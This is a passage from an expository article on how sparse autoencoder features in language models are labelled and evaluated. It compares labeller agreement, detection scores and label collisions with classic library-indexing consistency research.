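Labellers can also disagree because they looked at different activations of the same feature. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. Their human experts tried to account for the whole range, so they wrote longer labels with more qualifications. Paulo and colleagues found the same trade-off when a language model wrote the explanations.

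Comparisons between explainers are hard to interpret when the explainers received different input. Kim and colleagues collected three labels for each of 16,384 features. They gave Llama 3.1 70B twenty snippets per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range. They took the other two labels, written by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from Neuronpedia, where the explainers had received different input. If two of these labels disagree, the models may have understood the same evidence differently or seen different evidence.

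To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for label scores. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score from one run to the next, and a value near 0 means that the scores are essentially unrelated. These are the results for detection:

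| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Replacing the explainer changed the scores far less than drawing new examples did. A new draw can affect a score through the test texts as well as the label, and the table doesn't separate these two effects. Still, anyone comparing people with models should at least give both the same examples.

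### A broad or a narrow label

Given the same evidence, one labeller may choose a general term and another a specific one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions and a newly trained explainer labels as the programming language Dart, with certain objects used in Dart code. Texts written to fit the broad label didn't activate the feature, but texts written to fit the narrow one activated it strongly. Neuronpedia labels another feature as third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles is what activates it. An indexer following Lancaster's rule of specificity would choose the narrow term in both cases.

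People don't consistently choose either level. The human labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study were detailed because the researchers wanted to cover edge cases. In a different collection of 722 hand-labelled features, the labels averaged 2.98 words, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). The annotators added a qualifying note for 70 of those features, which suggests they knew the short label left something out. The length of a label may therefore depend more on the labeller's instructions and purpose than on whether the labeller is a person or a model.

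### What is a feature "about"?

Indexing theorists have long debated a similar problem, which they call "aboutness". In *Two Kinds of Power* (1968), Patrick Wilson described several ways to find the subject of a text. A reader can ask what the author was trying to do, notice what stands out, count what the text refers to most often, or look for whatever holds the text together. Wilson argued that these methods can give different answers and that a text need not have one correct subject. Labeling a feature from its strongest activations resembles noticing what stands out, while labeling it from the whole range of activations resembles looking for what holds a text together. Wilson's method of asking about the author's purpose doesn't apply to features, because they have no author.

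M. E. Maron tried to make aboutness measurable in *On Indexing, Retrieval and the Meaning of About* (1977). Under one of Maron's definitions, which is based on searchers' behavior, a document is about a topic to the extent that it satisfies people who search for that topic. Detection is similar in that it tests what a reader can do with a feature's label rather than what the feature means. Maron's measure would change with the group of searchers, just as a detection score changes with the choice of texts.

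Raya Fidel, in *User-Centered Indexing* (1994), contrasted indexing that starts from the document with indexing that starts from the requests the document might answer. This suggests asking what a feature's label is for. A researcher who wants to find texts that trigger a feature needs a label that describes its inputs, while one who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what the feature promotes. *From Input to Output* gives some evidence that describing both inputs and outputs helps with changing behaviour. On a test of 500 pairs of concepts and features, a filter based on both descriptions chose features for this purpose better than one based on an output score alone.

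The analogy with documents has a limit. Two indexers may have no way to settle what an article is about, but researchers can test a feature's input label and output label separately. If both pass, the labels don't conflict, provided that each makes clear whether it describes the feature's input or its output.

### Who has measured agreement directly?

A study modelled on the MEDLINE tests would give several people and several language models the same snippets and instructions for a feature, have each write a label, and measure how closely the labels agree. No published study appears to have done this with free-text labels. In most of the available work, people judge labels that a model has written.

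*C²R* (2026) may come closest to testing this. Three annotators repeated both the explainer's and the judge's steps for 30 features, and each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between human and model scores was 0.74. The match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the texts activated the features, because two judges who always answered "no" would match perfectly. Neither figure shows whether the people's labels resembled the model's, since both compare only predictions or scores.

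In *From Input to Output*, two researchers independently rated the same 40 features. They agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether an explanation linking a feature's input and output was plausible. They agreed on only 70.0% of decisions about whether the input and output meanings were equivalent, linked or unconnected, even with both descriptions in front of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.826 for the first task and 0.576 for the second. The disagreement on the second task makes the 29.3% figure for equivalent meanings less reliable.

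Other studies report human ratings without showing how closely the raters agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had six graduate students rate model-written labels for 100 features, and the ratings broadly followed the automatic tests. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), paid online workers rated how interpretable features were from 0 to 100. The paper warns that a random sample of annotators would probably have varied more.

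For agreement between models, Kim and colleagues offer a way to compare free-text labels. They split each label into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so a long label doesn't count for more. With N explainers, the score for group k is:

Sₖ = (eₖ − 1) / (N − 1) × (total weight of the phrases in the group)

Here eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in the group. The consensus for the feature is the sum of the group scores divided by N. Suppose three explainers write "mentions of cats", "feline animals", and "cats; affectionate words". The group about cats includes all three explainers and has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5, so it scores 2.5. The phrase about affection comes from only one explainer, so it scores 0. The consensus is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. Kim and colleagues point out that explainers may also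 agree because they share the same biases.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that when they changed the explainer or the examples, the labels stayed similar by two automatic measures of meaning, even where the scores varied a lot. The labels may really have agreed, or the similarity measures may have missed small differences that affected the judge's scores.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence similar to that from the accidental duplicates in MEDLINE. Song and colleagues trained separate SAEs, matched features that pointed in similar directions, and had a language model label each one independently. GPT-4.1 then rated how similar the labels were. The most closely matched features received labels with nearly the same meaning, so labelling can be fairly repeatable when the features are almost identical.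 However, a model wrote both labels and another model compared them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made new labels for 1,080 features that already had labels on Neuronpedia, which is close to a repeat-labelling study. The new labels passed the input test 48% of the time and the old ones 46%, but similar averages don't show that the two labels for each feature agreed. Researchers have measured repeat labelling more directly for semantic regexes, a restricted language for writing labels.

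### A labeller trained on existing labels

If labels reflect choices about evidence and scope, a model trained on them may learn those choices as well. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to label a feature from its direction alone, without any activating texts. They add the direction to the model's activations at one layer while the model reads a fixed prompt:

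h′ = h + α n v

In this formula, h is the original activation, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that point, and α is the strength, normally 0.2. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the model completes it. The researchers trained only the parts of the model after that layer, using up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia.

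In a hand check of 200 random features from one dictionary, 155 had no coherent pattern in their strongest examples. Neuronpedia's labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. The researchers therefore used a language model to filter the labels, keeping those that were specific and matched a consistent pattern in the strongest examples.

The best version was built on Gemma 3 27B. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% and 56.1% of the features in two sets of 1,000 that it had not seen in training, and for 80.5% of 200 features from the start of the dictionary. Before training, the same model reached at most 2.5%. But the judge counted two labels as agreeing even if one was broader than the other, or if they had a strong direct association. "Web development" and "Dart" might well count as a match, so these percentages can't show whether the model has learned to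 write labels as broad as Neuronpedia's.

Meng and colleagues warn that their model may inherit errors from the labels used to train it. It may also inherit a tendency to describe what triggers a feature rather than what the feature does, because the labels came from activating texts and the filter checked them against those same texts. A label such as "predicts words about applications" would probably have failed the filter even if it described the feature's effect correctly. Yet the model learns to name what triggers a feature from the direction that the feature adds to the activations, which is evidence about its output.

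Agreement fell in later layers. With 12,000 training examples, the 27B model agreed with Neuronpedia on 48.1% of features at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53, on the less strictly filtered of the two larger sets. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model has fewer layers left to process a direction added later, and note that the features also differ between layers. A mismatch between input labels and output directions could also contribute, but testing this would require comparing the model's labels with descriptions of both what activates each feature and how it affects the output.

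The model sometimes departs from Neuronpedia's style, however. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model answered "forever". For another, whose strongest token was always "lively", the model replaced "energetic social activities and atmospheres" with "lively atmosphere". The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often the model departs from its training labels. *SAEExplainer* uses feedback from the feature's own activations to improve the labels, which may reduce dependence on the training labels.

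## Does agreement or a high score show that a label is right?

Neither agreement nor a high score is enough to show that a label is right. Two labellers can make the same mistake, and a judge can give a high score to a label that is far too broad. But frequent disagreement shows that some labels are wrong or incomplete, and average scores can often show which of two labelling methods works better.

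### Indexers who agree on the wrong terms

Researchers who measured indexing consistency often assumed that consistent indexing was good indexing. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, stated two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected and refuted both with a counterexample.

In an invented example, an article called "Aspirin: A Bitter Pill?" is about preventing strokes in older people with diabetes. Searchers might look for it under aspirin, stroke, diabetes or older people. Two indexers read only the title, and two others read the article.

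| Indexers | Terms | Agreement (Hooper) | Topics each covers | Wrong terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | Both: aspirin, taste | 100% | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Whole article | One: aspirin, stroke, diabetes; the other: aspirin, stroke, older people | 50% | 3 of 4 | 0 |

The indexers who relied on the title agree perfectly, but people searching for three of the four topics will miss the article, and people interested in taste will find it by mistake. Either of the other indexers would serve searchers better. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (Hjørland, 2006) mentions that indexers can produce consistent but bad work by relying heavily on titles.

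Cooper concluded that consistency would be of little use for judging quality until someone derived equations relating it to successful retrieval. In the same journal issue, Zunde and Dexter's *Indexing consistency and quality* (1969) proposed separate measures for the two. Their consistency measure gives more credit for agreement on important terms, but the title readers would still score high on it because they agree on everything.

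Rolling (1981), in *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency*, also distinguished consistency from quality and effectiveness. As Golub, Soergel and colleagues (2016) explain in *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification*, Rolling defined quality as how accurately the indexing represents a document's content, and effectiveness as whether searchers find the document every time it is relevant. Rolling showed that the three don't necessarily rise and fall in proportion, but still suggested consistency as a measure of quality for working databases without reference indexing to compare with. That seems reasonable if the indexers work separately, read the whole document and follow the same policy on exhaustivity. Consistency fails as a measure of quality if the indexers share a source of error, as the title readers do.

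Labeling a feature from the snippets that activate it most strongly can be like indexing a document from its title. Two explainers who see only those snippets may agree on a label that misses most of the feature's range. EleutherAI reported in a 2024 blog post that language models' explanations of features were similar to people's. This is encouraging, but similar explanations can share an error if they come from the same few examples.

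A reference label can also be wrong. Golub and colleagues cite studies in which software assigned many bad terms but also found, on average, one good term per document that human indexers had missed. Similarly, a new feature label that differs from Neuronpedia's may be better.

### Why disagreement still matters

Dagobert Soergel, one of Golub's co-authors, argued in 1994 that consistency is necessary for correct indexing but not sufficient. If all indexers choose the correct terms, they must agree, so low agreement means some of them are making mistakes.

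This puts a limit on accuracy. Suppose that each item has only one right answer and that two labellers agree on a share A of the items. On every other item, at least one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can be at most:

(1 + A) / 2

In *From Input to Output*, two researchers sorted features into three categories and agreed 70.0% of the time. If only one category is right for each feature, their average accuracy was at most 85%. It could have been much lower, because they could have agreed on the wrong category.

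The estimate becomes more exact if the labellers' errors are independent. For yes-or-no decisions by two people who are each right with probability q, the expected agreement is:

A = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 70% then implies that each person is right about 82% of the time, assuming both do better than chance. The calculation doesn't work for labellers who learned the same bad habits or for language models that share biases.

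Low agreement also affects searchers, who have to think of the term the indexer chose. Indexers at PsycINFO agreed on 63.3% of terms by Rolling's measure. If a searcher's terms matched the database's terms at the same rate, and each match were independent, a search requiring three terms would find about 25% of the relevant records (0.633³).

Scores are also limited by their reliability. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with any lasting property of an item can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.07 across random draws of examples, so a single detection score could correlate at most about 0.42 or 0.26 with a lasting property of the feature, such as how easy it is to interpret.

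The limit on labellers' accuracy holds only if there is one right answer. Golub and colleagues point out that a term can be correct under a policy of high exhaustivity, which covers more of a document's topics, but wrong under a policy of low exhaustivity. Hjørland questions the assumption that each document has one objectively best indexing, but also reports that Svenonius and McGarry studied 100 books and found that subject headings can be assigned objectively. A feature can likewise have two right labels, one for the inputs that activate it and one for its effect on the output. Disagreement is therefore much better evidence of error when the labellers have the same instructions about what to describe and how specific to be.

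### How a broad label earns a high score

Detection compares a label with the feature's actual activity, but a test without near misses can still give a high score to a label that is too broad, as in the example of banks and rivers.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation that it activates on every "stop" still got a high score on an older simulation test, because the score depended disproportionately on recall. The explanation covered all the activating texts and lost little for also covering many others. The paper warns that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

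A simple formula shows how large the effect can be in detection. In a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a judge who applies the label exactly will have an accuracy of:

(r + 1 − b) / 2

Here r is the share of activating texts that fit the label, and b is the share of non-activating texts that fit it. Suppose that "stop" occurs in 1 of every 200 snippets, but the feature activates on only 1 in 4,000. For the label "stop", r is 100%. The results then depend on how the researcher chooses the non-activating texts:

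| Non-activating texts | Expected accuracy of "stop" |
|---|---|
| Random snippets | 99.8% |
| Half random, half other uses of "stop" | 75% |
| Only other uses of "stop" | 50% |

With random snippets, the label looks almost perfect, but only 5% of the texts it describes would activate the feature. Someone using the label to search for activating texts would get nineteen false matches for every correct one.

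In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that don't activate a feature but resemble ones that do. They report that existing explanations tend to be too broad and to fail to account for features that respond to several different things. Their method builds an explanation from separate components and refines it in steps, so it can describe more than one meaning for a feature.

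The choice of near misses also affects the score. The score in the table is 75% because half of the non-activating texts contain "stop", but another researcher could reasonably choose a quarter. Scores from tests with different near misses can't be compared directly. Researchers also have to know which near misses to look for, and the obvious ones may not be the ones that matter.

Writing new texts to fit the label can reveal the same fault. *SAEExplainer* used this method to show that "web development instructions" was too broad a label for a feature that activates on Dart code. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further with SAGE, an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

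This kind of testing is especially useful for labels that credit a feature with an ability. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They rewrote the reasoning texts that activated the features most strongly and found versions that suppressed the activation. A later version of the paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. If a detection test compared ordinary reasoning texts with random other texts, the reasoning texts would contain the same patterns, so the label "reasoning" could get a high score.

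### High scores for random networks

Even an accurate label may describe something that the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 sampled features per SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing.

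In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. The scores of trained and random networks differed more in small models, so fuzzing can sometimes tell trained networks from random ones.

The labels that scored highly for random networks could still be correct. A random network receives real text, in which most words are rare, and its random calculations preserve some of that structure. If one of its features activates only on "bank", "the word 'bank'" is an accurate label. But the label's high score isn't evidence that the network has learned to do anything with the word.

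Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens a feature responds to, which they measured with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With a base-2 logarithm, H is 0 if one token accounts for all the activation and 3 if eight tokens have equal shares. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where features are usually more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models. Heap and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

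In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from up to 15 strongly activating texts each, and a separate copy judged the labels on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. The average score was about 0.87, versus 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

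That comparison is weaker evidence against the scores than it may appear, because the SAE's encoder, which determines the texts that activate each feature, could still learn freely in this version. The labels describe those texts, so they could be accurate even if the directions were mostly random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Detection was therefore much better at revealing random activation patterns than random directions. The test also used random non-activating texts, and using near misses instead might have separated the SAEs further.

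In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. An explainer could accurately label an SAE feature that matched none of the known features, but the label would not name any of the features that produced the data. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

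### What a low score leaves open

Low scores are also hard to interpret. In an informal experiment on 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two sets of labels. It wrote one set from each feature's five strongest activating examples, and the other from descriptions of Gemma's activations at those same points, generated by a separate system trained to put activations into words. Both sets scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

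The labels could differ despite their equal scores. For one feature, the label based on examples described parts of the word "Redbubble" (an online marketplace) and common function words in texts about it. The label based on activations described e-commerce listings and guides to selling. The feature also activated, more weakly, on a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit, which fit neither label.

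The researcher tested the labels on examples ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation, so labels based on the top five may have been too narrow. The feature may also have had no single pattern, or the judge may have applied the labels badly.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a score obtained through a label reflects the quality of the label, the scoring method and the feature together. The paper proposes tests of features that don't need a written label. These tests can help show whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, but anyone who wants to use a label still has to test it.

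### Four measures instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label from 0 to 1 on four measures to try to find the cause of a bad match.

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do new texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do? | The label is too vague or simply wrong |
| Responsiveness | Among existing texts, do those that fit the label activate the feature more strongly? | The feature doesn't reliably respond to what the label describes |
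| Purity | Do the feature's strongest activations all fit the label? | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's strength make the model write more about the labelled concept? | The feature has little effect of the kind the label suggests |

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. If P is 90%, the score is 0.8.

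To measure purity, Puri and colleagues rank texts by activation and calculate average precision. Suppose the first, second and fourth texts fit the label and the third doesn't. The share of fitting texts so far is 1 at the first text, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the fourth, and the score is their average, about 0.92. The score would be lower if the unrelated text ranked first instead of third.

Faithfulness compares the model's output at different feature strengths:

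(Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and Rₘₐₓ is the highest share at any strength tested. If 10% of continuations mention cats when a cat feature is set to zero, and 55% do at the best strength, the score is 0.5. If the share never rises above R₀, the score is 0.

Comparing a label's scores can show how to improve it. One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored well on responsiveness and purity but poorly on clarity, because newly written sentences about belts rarely contain the expression. A more specific label should solve this. Another feature's label described the main concept correctly but had low purity, so it needed to mention the feature's other meanings.

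The "belt" example also shows that an overly broad label can still have high purity. The label's high purity suggests that few existing texts in the test mentioned ordinary belts without activating the feature. Like detection, purity depends on the available near misses, which in this case came from the newly written texts.

Puri and colleagues used the four measures to check existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The explainer had been trained on labels chosen for their simulation scores, which may have taught it to write labels that score well on simulation but have lower purity.

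These measures still need a judge to rate texts, and judges are least consistent on borderline cases. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, the two models agreed on 93.4% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to a concept, 79.3% of those it rated as clearly expressing the concept, and only 44.8% of those it rated as partly expressing it. Puri and colleagues leave out the partial cases when calculating responsiveness and purity, which makes the scores more stable but removes some of the texts that would show where a label stops applying.

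### Do inconsistent judges change the ranking?

Researchers who test search systems have the same problem with human judges. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes an early test in which two groups used competing methods to index the same 15,000 documents and search them for 98 requests. The groups couldn't agree on which documents were relevant. Even after they reviewed each other's choices, their agreement was only 30.9%, and the test ended there.

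Later researchers asked whether such disagreement changes which system ranks highest. Saracevic found seven studies that compared results under different sets of relevance judgements. In Cleverdon's 1970 study of 19 indexing languages, rankings based on three new judges' decisions correlated with the original ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. In 2000, Voorhees published two tests, one comparing 33 search techniques and the other 74. The judges agreed on only 30% and 33% of relevant documents, yet the rankings stayed largely the same. Most of the other studies also found stable average rankings, although Wallis and Thom found that two closely matched techniques changed places.

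Judges can disagree and still rank systems in the same order, because many of their differences affect all systems in a similar way. If a strict judge lowers one labelling method's average from 80% to 65% and another's from 74% to 59%, the first is still six points ahead. The ranking can change if the judge's errors favour one method. This could happen when a language model judges some labels that it wrote itself, which may partly explain why human experts scored below machines. The stable rankings in Saracevic's review therefore support comparisons between people and models less strongly than comparisons between two prompts given to the same explainer.

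*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores for features when the test used only random text fragments instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. SAE features still consistently scored above the baseline methods, so the change in test texts affected the absolute scores much more than the ranking.

That result doesn't guarantee that every score can rank systems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. The checks included rerunning a test on the same SAE with a different random seed, comparing scores with known answers on artificial data, and seeing whether scores could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the tests failed several checks at their usual settings, and the others were noisier and less able to separate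 SAEs than researchers had assumed. These tests compare SAEs rather than labels, but a labelling method could be checked just as simply by repeating its score with a new seed.

Rankings are also less stable for individual cases than for averages. In a 1992 study of six ways to represent documents, Burgin found that average performance did not differ noticeably across four sets of judgements, but performance did differ for many individual queries. If a label has a true detection accuracy of 85%, its measured accuracy on 100 independent texts has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, while the average for 200 such labels has a standard error of only about 0.25 points. A test can therefore be precise enough to choose between two explainers but too noisy to show which of two similar labels better fits a particular feature.

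Which method scores best can also depend on the cases chosen. Voorhees found in 2001 that the systems best at finding highly relevant documents weren't the same as those best at finding relevant documents in general. Similarly, the labelling method with the highest average score over a whole dictionary may not be the best for the few features that a safety auditor needs, especially if those features are rare or abstract. To find out, a researcher would have to score the methods separately on those features, with near misses chosen for each one.

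## How many features end up with the same label?

A label can describe a feature accurately and also fit many others. In a 2026 count of 722 hand-labelled features, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". A detection test can easily miss this because it checks one feature at a time. How much shared labels matter depends on whether the user wants one particular feature or a group of related ones.

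### How much a common term tells a reader

Indexers usually treat specificity as a matter of meaning, so "cocoa" is more specific than "beverage". In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1972) argued that specificity should depend on how often a term is used. In a collection of 797 documents on information science, the word stem "index" occurred in 199. The word has a fairly exact meaning, but a search for it would return a quarter of the collection.

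Spärck Jones therefore gave rarer terms more weight when matching documents to a request. The original weights were whole numbers. In a collection of 200 documents, a term that occurred in 90 of them had a weight of 2, and a term that occurred in three had a weight of 7. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives the form that later became standard:

weight = log(N / n)

N is the number of documents, and n is the number that have the term. With a base-2 logarithm, the weight is in bits, and each bit halves the number of documents left to consider. "Index" has a weight of 2 bits because it halves the collection twice.

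Robertson warns that this weight is hard to justify as information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For example, a search uses only the terms in the request, whereas in Shannon's theory every other term in a document would carry information too. Identifying a feature from its label is a simpler problem. Suppose someone picks one of N features at random and reveals its label, which n features share. The number of candidates falls from N to n, so the label supplies log₂(N/n) bits.

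Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. The label "plural nouns" narrows the choice to 101 features, which supplies log₂(722/101), or 2.84 bits. Choosing among those 101 takes another 6.66 bits.

### A count of 722 hand-written labels

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann analysed labels published with *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The researchers on that project wrote the labels for features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. McCann calls it a "descriptive collision" when several features have the same label.

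| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelled features | 722 |
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Features that share their label | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features in groups of ten or more | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 (14.0%) |
| Bits needed to identify one feature | 9.50 |
| Bits that a label supplies on average | 6.65 (70.0% of 9.50) |

McCann calls the average number of bits supplied the *descriptive resolution* of a set of labels:

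R = log₂N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂nₐ

Here nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all labels. The sum is the average number of bits still missing after reading the label. If four features have the labels "cats", "cats", "dogs" and "birds", identifying one takes 2 bits. The label "cats" leaves 1 bit missing, and half of the features have that label, so R is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. R is also the average over all features of log₂(N/n), the standard form of Spärck Jones's weight. Researchers have applied the same kind of measure to tags on web pages.

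In McCann's data, an average of 2.85 bits is missing, which is like having to choose among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of this. The formula also separates two causes. Even if the researchers had used their 235 labels equally often, they would have supplied at most log₂ 235, or 7.88 bits, so 1.62 of the missing bits come from having too few labels. The other 1.23 come from using some labels much more than others.

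Features probably share labels because labellers use the same familiar phrases. McCann argues instead that short labels make sharing unavoidable, and 73% of the labels here have three words or fewer. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences. Even if only one in a thousand made sense, there would be a million possible labels, enough to give every feature in most dictionaries its own. Better instructions might therefore reduce the repetition without making labels much longer.

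### How far the numbers can be trusted

McCann's paper gives the mean group size as 3.07 features, which is simply 722 divided by 235. This is an average over labels, and 129 of the labels occur only once. Each of them counts as much as "plural nouns" does. For someone who starts from a feature, a better average weights each group by its size:

Σ nₐ² / N

The average feature belongs to a group of about 22 features with the same label, not three. The fifteen largest groups, which the paper lists, contribute 20 to this average, and the paper's other totals imply that the remaining groups contribute about two. Without the features labelled "plural nouns", the average is about nine.

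Some of the counts are unclear. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate removed, which should leave 746 features rather than 722. The missing 24 are about 3% of the total, so they are unlikely to change the overall findings. In the text, "plural nouns" spans 18 layers, but the table counts combinations of layer and component, so the number of layers may be smaller.

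The choice of features matters much more. They come from circuits, which are sets of features that work together to produce a behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* traced circuits for four kinds of subject-verb agreement, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". It also studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Two of the agreement circuits share more than 85% of their features. Of the fifteen most common labels in McCann's table, thirteen concern singular and plural forms, and the other two are "she" and "he". Features that contribute to the same task will often deserve similar labels, so 82.1% is probably too high for a typical sample of features.

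A random sample could have the opposite problem and miss collisions. If 100 features in a dictionary of 16,384 deserved the same label, a random sample of 200 would contain about one of them on average, too few to show the collision. Measuring how common collisions are requires labels for a whole dictionary, or at least for the sampled features and their closest neighbours.

McCann didn't measure machine-written labels but expects them to repeat at least as often as the researchers' labels, because explainers are given less evidence. Counting identical labels might find fewer repeats, though, since language models vary their wording. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B "the plural form of nouns". Neuronpedia also has the labels "variations and plural forms of nouns" for a feature in layer 5 and "references to plural forms of nouns" for one in Pythia-70M.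 McCann's formula would treat these as three unrelated labels and give each full credit, but a reader could hardly tell from them how the features differ. These examples don't show how common the problem is. To find out, a researcher would have to group labels by meaning before counting, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared explainers.

The hand-written labels have some of this variation too. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, which together cover 41 features. If they mean the same thing, the true resolution is slightly lower than 6.65 bits.

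### When two features are really different

Some repetition may be harmless. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann points out that features in different layers can't be the same SAE feature. But a model passes information from one layer to the next, so a feature in layer 6 may continue what a feature in layer 5 does, and the same label could be right for both. McCann accepts that some repeated labels may result from how the model works rather than from a fault in the labels.

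Within one layer, researchers can compare features directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends looking for duplicates by measuring the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. But cosine similarity alone can't establish whether two features are duplicates. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have the same direction and never activate together, or have directions at right angles and always activate together.

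*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a real case close to the first kind, in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". At least one was active at 366 places in the test text, but both were active at only seven. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. The two features would need different labels if the labeller described their inputs, but might share one if the labeller described their outputs.

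Zhang and Wang call this pattern *feature sharding*. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% activated at largely separate places. The more similar two features' directions were, the more similar their explanations tended to be, but the rank correlation was only 0.42. Near-duplicate directions were most common among the features that contribute most to the activations. In the median SAE, the top quarter of features by contribution had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average. Labels may therefore repeat most often among the features researchers are most likely to see, though Zhang and Wang didn't count identical labels.

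### Testing a label against its neighbours

McCann proves that detection can't reveal that two features share a label if they activate on exactly the same test texts, because both must get the same score. But this proof covers only cases in which no description of the features' inputs could distinguish them on those texts. When two features activate on different texts, detection can reveal a shared label if the non-activating texts for one feature include some that activate the other. Randomly chosen texts may include too few of these.

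*Discrimination scoring*, which McCann proposes as a remedy, selects these near misses systematically:

1. Record which texts in a reference collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature being tested, f, find the k features whose activating texts overlap most with its own, according to Hooper's measure.
3. For each of these neighbours, g, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
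4. Give a judge the label for f and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
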